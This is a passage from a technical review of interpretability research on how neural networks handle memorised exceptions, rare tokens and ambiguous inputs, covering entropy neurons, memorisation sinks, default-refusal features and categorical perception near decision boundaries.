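Maini and colleagues also trained networks designed to store memorised labels in a fixed set of units. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some units in every layer always on. For each training image, the network also switches on that image's own small selection of the remaining units. After training, the experimenters switch off all of these image-specific units. The table shows accuracy before and after, counting the wrong label as correct for mislabelled images.

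| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to complete forgetting. If the network classified the mislabelled images as it does new ones, it would get about 17% of them wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give about 2% of the images their particular wrong label.

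The network stopped correctly classifying about 9% of the clean images in CIFAR-10. Most of these turned out to be ambiguous, exceptional or mislabelled in the original dataset, so the image-specific units come close to being dedicated units for hard cases.

But Maini and colleagues decided in advance that each of these units would rarely be active, so the result shows only that a network can keep its exceptions in separate units. Their own comparisons suggest that ordinary training often doesn't put them there. A network with ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random during training, still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels, and one with only 40% of its weights fitted 99.8%. When the researchers raised the share of always-on units from 10% to 60%, accuracy on the wrong labels after removing the rarely active units rose from about 3% to between 5% and 7%, so some of the memorising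 had moved into the shared units.

The separation is artificial, but it can be useful. When Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the method to CelebA, turning off the image-specific units raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of new images from about 45% to about 80%.

### What ordinary training does with exceptions

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether a language model stores memorised text in separate neurons on its own. They trained one model on simple stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In a second training set, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, and switched those neurons off. One method removed the memorised random strings with little damage to the model. Both methods struggled to remove the ordinary stories, and doing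 so did more harm to the model's general ability.

This difference matters for the first view because a confusable input, which by definition resembles ordinary inputs, is more like an ordinary story than a random string. A random string shares almost nothing with other text, so the model can store it separately. An ordinary story uses the same words and grammar as other text, and the model seems to memorise it with the same mechanisms it uses for that text. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent doesn't arrive at the solution that keeps the memory separate, because reusing existing features requires smaller weights.

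Ghosal and colleagues tried to force a separation by letting repeated stories change one set of neurons, the memory neurons, and all other stories change the rest, but this slowed the model's learning. The longer the model trained, the more removing the memory neurons hurt its general performance, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. A drop in performance after removing a unit therefore doesn't prove that the unit performed the function being studied.

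A version of example-tied dropout did work. In it, each story always switched on the same selection from a pool of neurons called memorisation sinks. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a repeated story between showings because other text overwrites it. Neurons that are off for most other text are largely protected from this, so the memory builds up in them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. This gives the first view a plausible mechanism, since other text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact stored in a rarely active unit. However, an ordinary network has no labels to determine which neurons to reserve, and the method already began to fail when half of the repeated stories' labels were inconsistent.

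Evidence from Pythia, a large open family of models, points partly the same way. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that the models memorised after more than five appearances in the training text with passages memorised after five or fewer. Updates from other text tended to push the weights towards forgetting the frequent passages, but on average neither helped nor harmed the rare ones. The same was true of rare passages that the models hadn't memorised, so although the lack of interference is consistent with a protected part of the network for rare memories, it isn't enough to show that one exists. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in the lower layers, removed memorised passages from the final model, but this doesn't identify special units, because many units could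 share those weights.

The clearest counterexample is a four-layer transformer that Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained to add four-digit numbers in *Reason to Rote*, with 5% of the sums in the training data wrong. The model first learned to add, and for a while it gave the correct answers even to the examples with wrong sums. It memorised the errors later, but its third layer still contained signs of the correct answer, which the last layer replaced with the memorised one.

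Du and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorised errors. For the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron was an ordinary one that responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum is 7,564, so the neuron should have been active. Its activation on this example fell from 2.07 before the model memorised the error to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern stayed much the same. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' earlier activations, the model lost most of its memorised errors and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

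Here the network stored an exception as a dip in the activity of a commonly active neuron, so a search for rarely active units would miss it. The model is tiny and the exceptions are arbitrary, but the first view should explain arbitrary exceptions most easily, since no general rule covers them.

Evidence from larger language models is mixed. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews one study that linked memorised text to a particular attention head, and another that found the memory of a passage spread over many trigger words and bound up with general language ability. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing the neurons identified for one passage often disrupted the recall of others. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) infers that specific memory components exist because, when noise is added, later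 layers largely recover but the exact text doesn't come back. But a memory spread over many units could be just as fragile, because exact recall requires every word to be right.

### Neurons for compound words and rare words

Researchers have also looked for special neurons without starting from particular training examples. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time, in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found neurons in early layers that responded to compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from the combined meanings of its words. Those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, and identifying a compound reliably took several of them together. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broad contexts, such as French text. The compounds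 were more like confusing inputs than the broad contexts were, and the models represented them with overlapping combinations of neurons.

Rare words seem a better candidate for special treatment. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, examined the last layer of neurons in several language models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation, which changes the model's final hidden state from x to

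x + (n̄ − n)w,

where n is the neuron's activation, n̄ its average and w the list of weights through which it affects the hidden state. A neuron's influence is the average absolute change in the loss that results. They measured this on tokens from the less frequent half of the distribution, keeping only correctly spelled English words.

Ranking the neurons by influence revealed three phases. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the top 1.7% formed a plateau, with more influence than the trend among the rest would predict. Over the next 11% or so, influence fell as a power of the rank, and among the remaining 87% it fell much faster. The plateau was missing early in training and developed gradually. Some of its neurons raised the probability of rare tokens and others lowered it.

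Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, repeated the ranking with a stricter definition of rare tokens, the lowest 15% by frequency after removing an erratic group of extremely rare ones. The plateau appeared again for rare tokens in models from both the Pythia and GPT-2 families, while common tokens showed only a smooth decline. Something in the last layer therefore treats rare tokens differently.

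These neurons can't be units for particular words, though. In Pythia-410M, the plateau contains about 70 of 4,096 neurons, while the rarer half of the vocabulary contains about 25,000 tokens, so each neuron must affect many words. A neuron that lowered the scores of all rare tokens together would be highly influential by this measure, but it would be closer to the general units of the second view. The experiments also don't establish that the neurons are rarely active, because they measured influence on the loss, not how often each neuron is active.

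It is also unclear how far the plateau neurons work as a group. The main text of *Emergent Specialization* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of different plateau neurons, compared with 0.03 for random ones. Its appendix reports correlations between 0.004 and 0.052, hardly above those of random neurons and in one model slightly below. The two measures can differ because correlation subtracts each neuron's average first. Two neurons that hover around the same positive value and fluctuate independently have a cosine near 1 and a correlation near 0. The cosine of 0.41 may therefore reflect shared average levels rather than neurons that switch on for the same words. *Distributed Specialization* also measures how many dimensions are needed to describe the group's activity, and reports somewhat fewer for plateau neurons than for random ones in all five models.

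The same group argues that the neurons don't form a separate module. To test this, they linked neurons whose activations were related and calculated modularity, a score for how cleanly the links divide into clusters. In *Distributed Specialization*, plateau neurons scored between 0.27 and 0.39 and random neurons between 0.15 and 0.19. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons are spread out. A consistent difference of this size is poor evidence that clusters are absent. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) gives firmer support for the claim, because plateau and random neurons had practically the same scores in two models.

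Rare tokens also did not seem to reach these neurons by a special route. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens, and a dedicated module might have its own heads. Liu found that heads distributed their attention in much the same way for rare and common tokens. Switching off the most important head lowered the plateau neurons' activation by about 8%, while switching off a random head lowered it by about 7%. Switching off all the heads in a layer lowered it by more than 40%. These results are evidence against a module with its own input channel, but not against dedicated units. The conflict unit in the toy classifier also had no separate route, and combined evidence that the rest of the network used too.

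### Which of these cases are near a boundary

Most of this evidence is about rare inputs, which are not necessarily ambiguous or confusable. Examples include random strings, uncommon words and the Arabic script mentioned earlier. A subgroup that appears once in training may look like another class, as the kiwi does, or like nothing else in the data.

Most mislabelled images, by contrast, are clear pictures of their true class, and a network that hadn't memorised them would give their assigned label a very low probability. Once the network has memorised them, each sits in a small region of the assigned class surrounded by the region of another class, so it is probably close to a boundary. The experimenter created that boundary by changing the label of an unambiguous picture.

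Blond men in CelebA are both rare and confusable, because their hair colour suggests one answer and the usual association between hair colour and gender suggests the other. Compound words can be confusable without being rare. The only clearly ambiguous cases here are some of the images with high memorisation scores and some of the clean images that networks stopped classifying correctly under example-tied dropout. Neither study separates these from images that are merely unusual, and in the dropout study, the experimenters assigned the units themselves.

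## Second view: a few general units register doubt

The second view is that training produces a few general units that lower the network's confidence whichever classes are in doubt. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs it could confuse. A separate unit for each pair would take up a lot of the network's capacity, and most of those units would rarely be useful.

The best-understood candidates are entropy neurons in language models. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons raise the entropy of a model's predictions with little effect on its top choice.

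### Lower confidence, same answer

At the end of a transformer, layer normalisation rescales the final residual stream x to a standard size. A matrix W, the unembedding, then turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some details, the scores are

s = Wx / σ(x),

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.

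A neuron in the last layer with activation n adds nw to x, where w is the list of its outgoing weights. For most neurons, Ww is large for some tokens, so the neuron raises or lowers their scores. An entropy neuron has unusually large outgoing weights, but they point in a direction for which Ww is almost zero. It barely changes the top of the fraction and makes the bottom larger:

W(x + nw) / σ(x + nw) ≈ s × σ(x) / σ(x + nw).

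Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the tokens keep their ranking and the distribution becomes flatter. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the neuron adds a vector as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the total length grows by a factor of 1.41. The scores fall to 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 76.8%, 18.7% and 4.5%.

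This only works if some directions in the residual stream have little or no effect on the unembedding's output. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates in its residual stream and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so its unembedding could use every direction. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by how strongly they affect the output and found that the effect drops to almost zero for about the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions.

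To check the mechanism, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in four other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

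In the example above, flattening the distribution raises the loss by 0.12 if the first token is right and lowers it by 1.05 if the third is. If only those two outcomes are possible, flattening lowers the average loss when the third token is right more than about 10% of the time, although the model gave it a probability of 1.6%. An entropy neuron is therefore useful where the model would otherwise be overconfident. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 of the last layer, has this effect. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose on those where it was confidently wrong.

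A neuron that counters overconfidence can be more active on easy inputs than on hard ones. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. On the repeat, the model could copy from the first pass, and its loss and entropy fell sharply. Neuron 2378 became more active there, and capping its activity at the first-pass average cut the entropy by up to 70%. Its activity depended on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came next. When the researchers disabled the three strongest of these heads, the neuron's activity fell almost to its first-pass level.

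Repeated text is about the easiest text to predict, so this neuron lacks the selectivity for hard cases that a dedicated unit must have. It is probably not rarely active either, because names and phrases recur often in ordinary writing, although Stolfo and colleagues' main results don't include an activation frequency. The neuron does affect the model's confidence, and removing it does the most harm where the model is confidently wrong.

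Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which change scores directly. When the context gives little information about the next token, a model can sensibly fall back on predicting each token about as often as it occurs in general. Pythia-410M does something like this, since its predictions come closer to the overall token frequencies as their entropy rises. A token-frequency neuron shifts each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1 and one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the shift roughly doubles the common token's probability relative to the rare one's (1000^0.1 ≈ 2).

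One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves the predictions towards the tokens' overall frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

Each of these neurons affects all rare tokens at once, which may partly explain the plateau that Liu and colleagues found in the last layer of the same model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) extends the idea to the hidden state, arguing that coordinates with unusually large values favour frequent tokens.

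### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling is a standard way of correcting a network's confidence after training. It divides all the scores by a single number, the temperature, which the user sets to minimise the loss on held-out examples. In the three-token example, the entropy neuron had the same effect as a temperature of 1.41.

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) found that several language models were miscalibrated mainly because they were overconfident. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, temperature scaling and three similar corrections substantially reduced the calibration error without changing the model's answers. Temperature scaling applies one number to all inputs, so it would be unlikely to help this much if every confusable pair had its own unit and its own errors of confidence.

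But temperature scaling gives only weak support to the second view. With two classes, it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so it doesn't help the network tell hard inputs from easy ones. Something else has to produce that ranking, and ordinary features could do it by giving the two classes nearly equal scores in close cases.

An entropy neuron can do more, because it sets a different temperature for each token. Stolfo and colleagues isolate this effect by fixing a neuron at its average activation. This keeps the neuron's average contribution to the residual stream and removes only the variation from token to token, so the resulting change in loss comes from losing that variation.

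### Familiar names and a default refusal

A language model can also be uncertain because it never learned the relevant fact. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They found some latents that respond to names the model has facts about and others that respond to names it has no facts about. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* that steering these latents can induce or suppress hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

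Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller version of the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks the model a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes it more likely to decline. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

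The arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

This is good evidence for general units, since the same features are used for athletes, researchers and anyone else. But they are often active, because the "can't answer" features are on by default and the "known entity" features respond to every well-known name. They also don't register ambiguity. "Where did Michael Jordan study?" could be about the basketball player or the computer scientist, but the familiar name would push the model towards answering.

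### Ambiguity in a single coordinate

Zhang and colleagues come closest to claiming that there is a unit for ambiguous inputs. They call certain coordinates of the hidden state "ambiguity-encoding neurons". They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. The vague questions in SituatedQA lack a time or place. For example, adding "in Russia" makes "Who was the president in 1989?" clear. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the averaged hidden state at layer 14, using 400 vague and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each.

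They then ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe and added random noise to the top ones. Adding noise to one coordinate in Mistral, one in Gemma or three in Llama was enough to sharply reduce the probe's accuracy. They found the same coordinates on both datasets, and new probes that used only these did almost as well as the full ones.

For the steering test, Zhang and colleagues compared clear questions with vague ones on which the model had abstained, either by declining to answer or by asking for clarification. They derived a direction from the difference and applied it to 500 vague questions that the model had answered directly. Another language model judged whether the new responses were abstentions.

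| Model and dataset | Chosen coordinates | Accuracy, full probe | Accuracy, chosen only | Abstention, chosen steered | Abstention, all steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AmbigQA | 2070 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B, SituatedQA | 2070 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 23.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SituatedQA | 788, 1384, 4062 | 95.4% | 94.0% | 50.4% | 93.2% |
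| Gemma 7B, AmbigQA | 1995 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 13.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 7B, SituatedQA | 1995 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

These results are striking for one to three numbers out of several thousand, but they are also puzzling, because the models did badly at the same task. When Zhang and colleagues prompted them to say whether a question was ambiguous, or to show it by asking for clarification, accuracy never exceeded 61%. Either the models contain an excellent ambiguity signal that they barely use, or the probes detect some other difference between the two sets of questions.

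### Is the coordinate measuring length?

One candidate is the length of the question. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few "massive activations" in language models, values about 1,000 or more times as large as the typical one. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest were above 2,000, against a median of 0.2. They appear in a few fixed coordinates and on very few tokens, usually including the first. In Mistral-7B, the coordinate is 2070, the same one that Zhang and colleagues' probe singled out on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues used a later, instruction-tuned version of the model, but Sun and colleagues found that such tuning usually changes the positions and values of massive activations very little.

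The other two models also have massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports them in Llama-3-8B on the special token that marks the start of a text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports them in Gemma-7B only when that start token is present. They may occupy coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama and 1995 in Gemma, but this is this report's conjecture. Anyone with the models could check it by printing the hidden state of the first token.

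Averaging over tokens turns such a coordinate into a measure of length. If its value is 300 on the first token and close to zero on the rest, the average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 20 for one of 15. Clarified questions are usually longer, because people clarify a question by adding words. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" goes from eight words to ten when clarified, and the question about the president goes from six to eight.

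The value on the first token can't reflect ambiguity. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's state is the same whatever question follows. Any information about the question in the averaged coordinate has to come from the later tokens, where the coordinate is normally small, or from the number of tokens averaged.

This explanation is an inference from the published numbers. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between vague and clear questions of equal length. But it fits several of their other findings:

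- The chosen coordinates showed a much larger difference in average value between vague and clear questions than other coordinates did. A coordinate with values in the hundreds would do so after even a small change in length.
- The probes reached nearly their full accuracy before layer 5, and in Gemma the single coordinate passed 90% by layer 2. Massive activations arise in layer 2 of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the start token in Gemma 7B has a large norm from the beginning. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, the hidden state of such a token then changes little in later layers.
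- A probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, as a measure of length would if both datasets clarify questions by adding words.
- The probes classified 89% to 99% of questions from a trivia collection as clear. Trivia questions are often long, because the writer packs in clues.

Length alone may not account for such high accuracy. If the lengths of vague and clear questions followed bell curves of equal width, a single cut-off would classify 92% correctly only if the two averages were 2.8 standard deviations apart. A difference of two words would be that large only if lengths varied very little within each group.

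In Mistral, the average may depend on each question's punctuation, wording and formatting as well as its length. Without a start token, massive activations in that model can appear on punctuation marks and on words such as "of" and "and". Oh and colleagues found that adding a start token moves the massive activation from the first full stop to the start token.

Three simple tests would help settle this: training a probe on the number of tokens alone, comparing vague and clear questions of equal length, and leaving the first token out of the average. If the single coordinate lost most of its accuracy in the last test, it should not be called an ambiguity neuron. The full probes need the same checks because their input includes that coordinate.

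The steering results are separate evidence, because they concern what the coordinate does. Changing a massive activation can alter a model's behaviour. When Sun and colleagues set four such activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead had no noticeable effect, so the model depends on the values being present but makes little use of their variation. Changing a model's behaviour by steering such a coordinate therefore doesn't show that the coordinate carries information about ambiguity.

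Zhang and colleagues' steering did not simply damage the models, however. The steered models wrote coherent replies and still abstained on more than 92% of the questions where they had abstained before. Steering in the opposite direction turned 17% to 56% of abstentions into direct answers. The coordinates evidently have some influence on whether a model abstains.

A model can abstain without detecting that a question has a second reading. When asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, the steered Gemma model replied that it had no access to real-time information. The steered Llama model said that it couldn't search for a particular video. Both replies counted as abstentions, though neither mentions any ambiguity. Comparing these results with equally strong steering on other coordinates would show whether the chosen ones have any special role.

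Whether coordinate 2070 is rarely active depends on whether one counts tokens or questions. If its value is huge on only the first token, it is active on roughly one token in ten in these questions, but in every question, vague or clear.

### Doubt as an exception

In the default-refusal mechanism, the model declines unless something familiar suppresses the refusal. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found the reverse arrangement in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used short stories in which an object is in one of three boxes. The model should say that the object is in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but only that it might be there if the story rules out just one of them.

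Mazzaccara and colleagues analysed the model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from its input. From the features in layers 20 to 29, they selected the 20 that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model most strongly towards words such as "might". Suppressing these features on stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty reduced its success from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 leading certainty features on the certain stories changed nothing. They concluded that the model expresses certainty by default, through many shared features, and that a small group of features can override this default.

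Multiplying the uncertainty features' activations by 2.5 also corrected 32 of the 34 cases in which the model had wrongly expressed certainty. An effect on "might" and "could" is expected, because the selection favoured features that promote those words. Stronger evidence is that tripling the same features' activations turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know" when the instructions asked for that phrase. Amplifying the features also improved results in Italian and Chinese. But when the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, amplifying them lowered only one of the 241 scores of 5 that should have been lower.

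These features fit the definition of a dedicated unit better than entropy neurons do, because they are selective for uncertain stories and the model depends on them there. But Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed each group of features only on its own kind of story, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the uncertainty features would also hurt the model's performance on the certain stories. They also measured activity only on the stories. Several of the features respond to common words such as "may" and "could", so they may be active quite often in ordinary text.

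The stories aren't ambiguous either. "Is the pencil in the blue box?" has only one meaning, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer it. The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku may come from the kind of doubt involved, since Haiku was deciding whether it knew a fact about a person, while the other model was drawing a conclusion from a story. A single model could have both arrangements.

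Patel and colleagues tried to separate doubt from error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and sorted the answers by correctness and by entropy over the four options, leaving out the middle half of the entropy range. They then compared each latent's activity with its activity on confident right answers. Latents that were more active on uncertain right answers counted as uncertainty latents, and those more active on confident wrong answers counted as incorrectness latents. Some latents passed both tests.

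| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both | 102 | 934 |

These are too many latents to call "a few general units", though some may have passed by chance, since Patel and colleagues didn't correct for testing thousands of them. Suppressing a single uncertainty latent in a late layer lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. These latents must therefore help choose the answer as well as register doubt, unlike entropy neurons, which change confidence and mostly leave the answer alone. Suppressing the incorrectness latents had almost no effect. "Hallucination neurons", which researchers have also selected because their activity predicts false answers, may likewise not cause those answers.

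In Llama, suppressing 55 of the latents that passed both tests raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, while suppressing random latents did almost nothing. Patel and colleagues describe these latents as detrimental to the output, but that description leaves out calibration. With four options, an average entropy of 0.21 means that the model gives its top answer an average probability of at least 85%. Since it is right only 63% of the time, it is overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. The latents may have slightly impaired the model's choice of answer while keeping its confidence down.

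Just three of these latents, all from one middle layer of Llama, predicted whether the model's answer would be right almost as well as the entropy of its output did. When Patel and colleagues used the three to choose which questions the model should answer, accuracy rose to 81% on the 53% of questions it answered. This supports a compact, general signal of reliability, although other evidence suggests that confidence is spread over many latents. Patel and colleagues don't report how often the latents in any of these groups activate, so it is unknown whether the three are inactive on easy questions.

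Nikas and colleagues looked for a representation of ambiguity itself, without picking out individual units. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two grammatical structures, they found a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of clarified rewrites from that of the ambiguous sentences. Steering along these directions changed the models' judgements of ambiguity somewhat more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but the effect was weak. Steering could also produce misleading answers. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a steered model answered that the question was slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

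The directions were more useful in further training. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty on changes to the hidden state outside the span of the four directions, and applied it most strongly to examples that the model already got right. On AmbigQA, this lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 0.543 to 0.090. Fine-tuning without the penalty lowered it to 0.127, and fine-tuning with the same penalty but random directions lowered it to 0.136. The ambiguity directions therefore account for a small part of the improvement, although they did better than random ones. Nikas and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the directions represent ambiguity as such. As with single coordinates of the hidden state, the result also doesn't show that the directions are rarely active.

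## Third view: ordinary features settle close cases together

On the third view, the features that recognise clear birds and clear mammals also classify a bat, according to the balance between their responses, so the network needs no special units for doubt or for particular hard cases. This works only if those features respond differently to inputs that look nearly alike but belong to different classes, which means the network must be most sensitive to small differences near the decision boundary.

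Psychologists have found this pattern in people and animals and call it categorical perception. Two stimuli are easier to tell apart when they lie on opposite sides of a class boundary than when they differ by the same amount within one class. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, argue that any network that learns to classify efficiently should show the same effect.

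### Finer resolution near the boundary

Suppose that inputs vary along a single line, for example from a typical handwritten 4 to a typical 9, and let x be the position on that line. The categorical Fisher information measures how quickly the class probabilities change with x. If p(x) is the probability that an input at x is a 9, and p′(x) is the slope of p, then

F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / [p(x)(1 − p(x))].

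This quantity is small deep inside a class, where p stays near 0 or 1, and large where p changes quickly between them. It depends on the data, not on the network's neurons.

The neural Fisher information measures how much the neurons' activity changes with x, compared with the noise in that activity. If neuron i has average activation fᵢ(x), and every neuron has independent bell-shaped noise with variance σ², then

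F_code(x) = [f₁′(x)² + f₂′(x)² + …] / σ².

The inverse of F_code is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of x from the neurons' activity. Where F_code is large, the network can therefore distinguish inputs very close together.

Training links the two quantities through the loss. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal split the usual classification loss into a cost for reading the neurons' activity badly and a cost for information about the class that the activity has lost. With many neurons and weak noise, the information lost between x and the neurons is approximately

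½ × the average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x) over all inputs.

Blurring x does more harm where the class probabilities change faster with x. So if the network can't make F_code large everywhere, it should do so where F_cat is large.

For example, suppose half the inputs lie near the boundary, where F_cat is 1, and the other half lie well inside a class, where F_cat is 0.01. The network has a total F_code of 22 to divide between the two places. An even split of 11 and 11 gives a loss of about 0.023, while a split of 20 and 2 gives the lowest possible loss, about 0.014. When the total is fixed like this, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. If the limit is instead on how much information the neurons carry about x, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat itself. In both cases, the best F_code is higher where F_cat is higher.

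Both of these constraints average over the inputs, so they penalize precision less where inputs are rare. If a constraint penalizes precision equally everywhere, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of the product of F_cat and the density of inputs at x. A network under that constraint would represent rare close cases less precisely than common ones.

### Two bell curves

In the simplest case, the inputs of two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability p of the right-hand class is then 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), and F_cat is 4p(1 − p). F_cat equals 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at the centre of either class and 0.07 at x = 2. The ease of detecting a small difference in x grows with the square root of F_code, so if F_code is proportional to F_cat, a small difference is almost four times as easy to detect at the boundary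 as at x = 2.

The peak of F_cat moves off the boundary when one class is more spread out than the other. If the right-hand class has a standard deviation of 2, the formulas of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give a boundary at 0.24 and a peak at 0.81, where that class has a probability of 72%. At the boundary, F_cat is 73% of its peak value.

The peak lies to the right of the boundary because F_cat is p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared slope of the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The product p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, but the log odds change faster further to the right, where the density of the narrow class falls ever more steeply. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the peak is only 0.10 from the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the peak generally stays close to the boundary unless the spreads are very different.

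### From a 4 to a 9

To test the theory, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They made a series of 31 images in which a 4 gradually turns into a 9, and added noise to the last hidden layer. After training, F_code was highest around the point where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The same happened with a series from 1 to 7, and in a network with four hidden layers.

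They also plotted the average activations of 20 neurons from the last hidden layer. Many changed smoothly along each series, with the steepest changes roughly in the transition between the two digits. A neuron whose activation keeps rising from 4 to 9 is most active on clear 9s and only moderately active on ambiguous digits. It isn't selective for ambiguous digits, but it is most useful for telling them apart. So the network can devote more of its resources to the boundary without any dedicated unit.

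The theory doesn't rule out dedicated units, however. It predicts how finely a network should resolve the region around the boundary, but not which kinds of neuron do it, because F_code depends only on the sum of the squared slopes. A neuron that is most active at the boundary has a slope of zero there, so it adds nothing to F_code at that point, even if the network uses it to lower its confidence. But several neurons with narrow peaks spread closely around the boundary would make F_code large, and each would be active mainly on close cases. The plotted activations favour ordinary neurons, but they come from small networks that classify digits.

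### Evidence for and against at once

Ordinary features can also reject lookalikes through inhibition. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studied images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature. The bat from the toy classifier is an example, because its wings count for "bird" and its fur counts against it.

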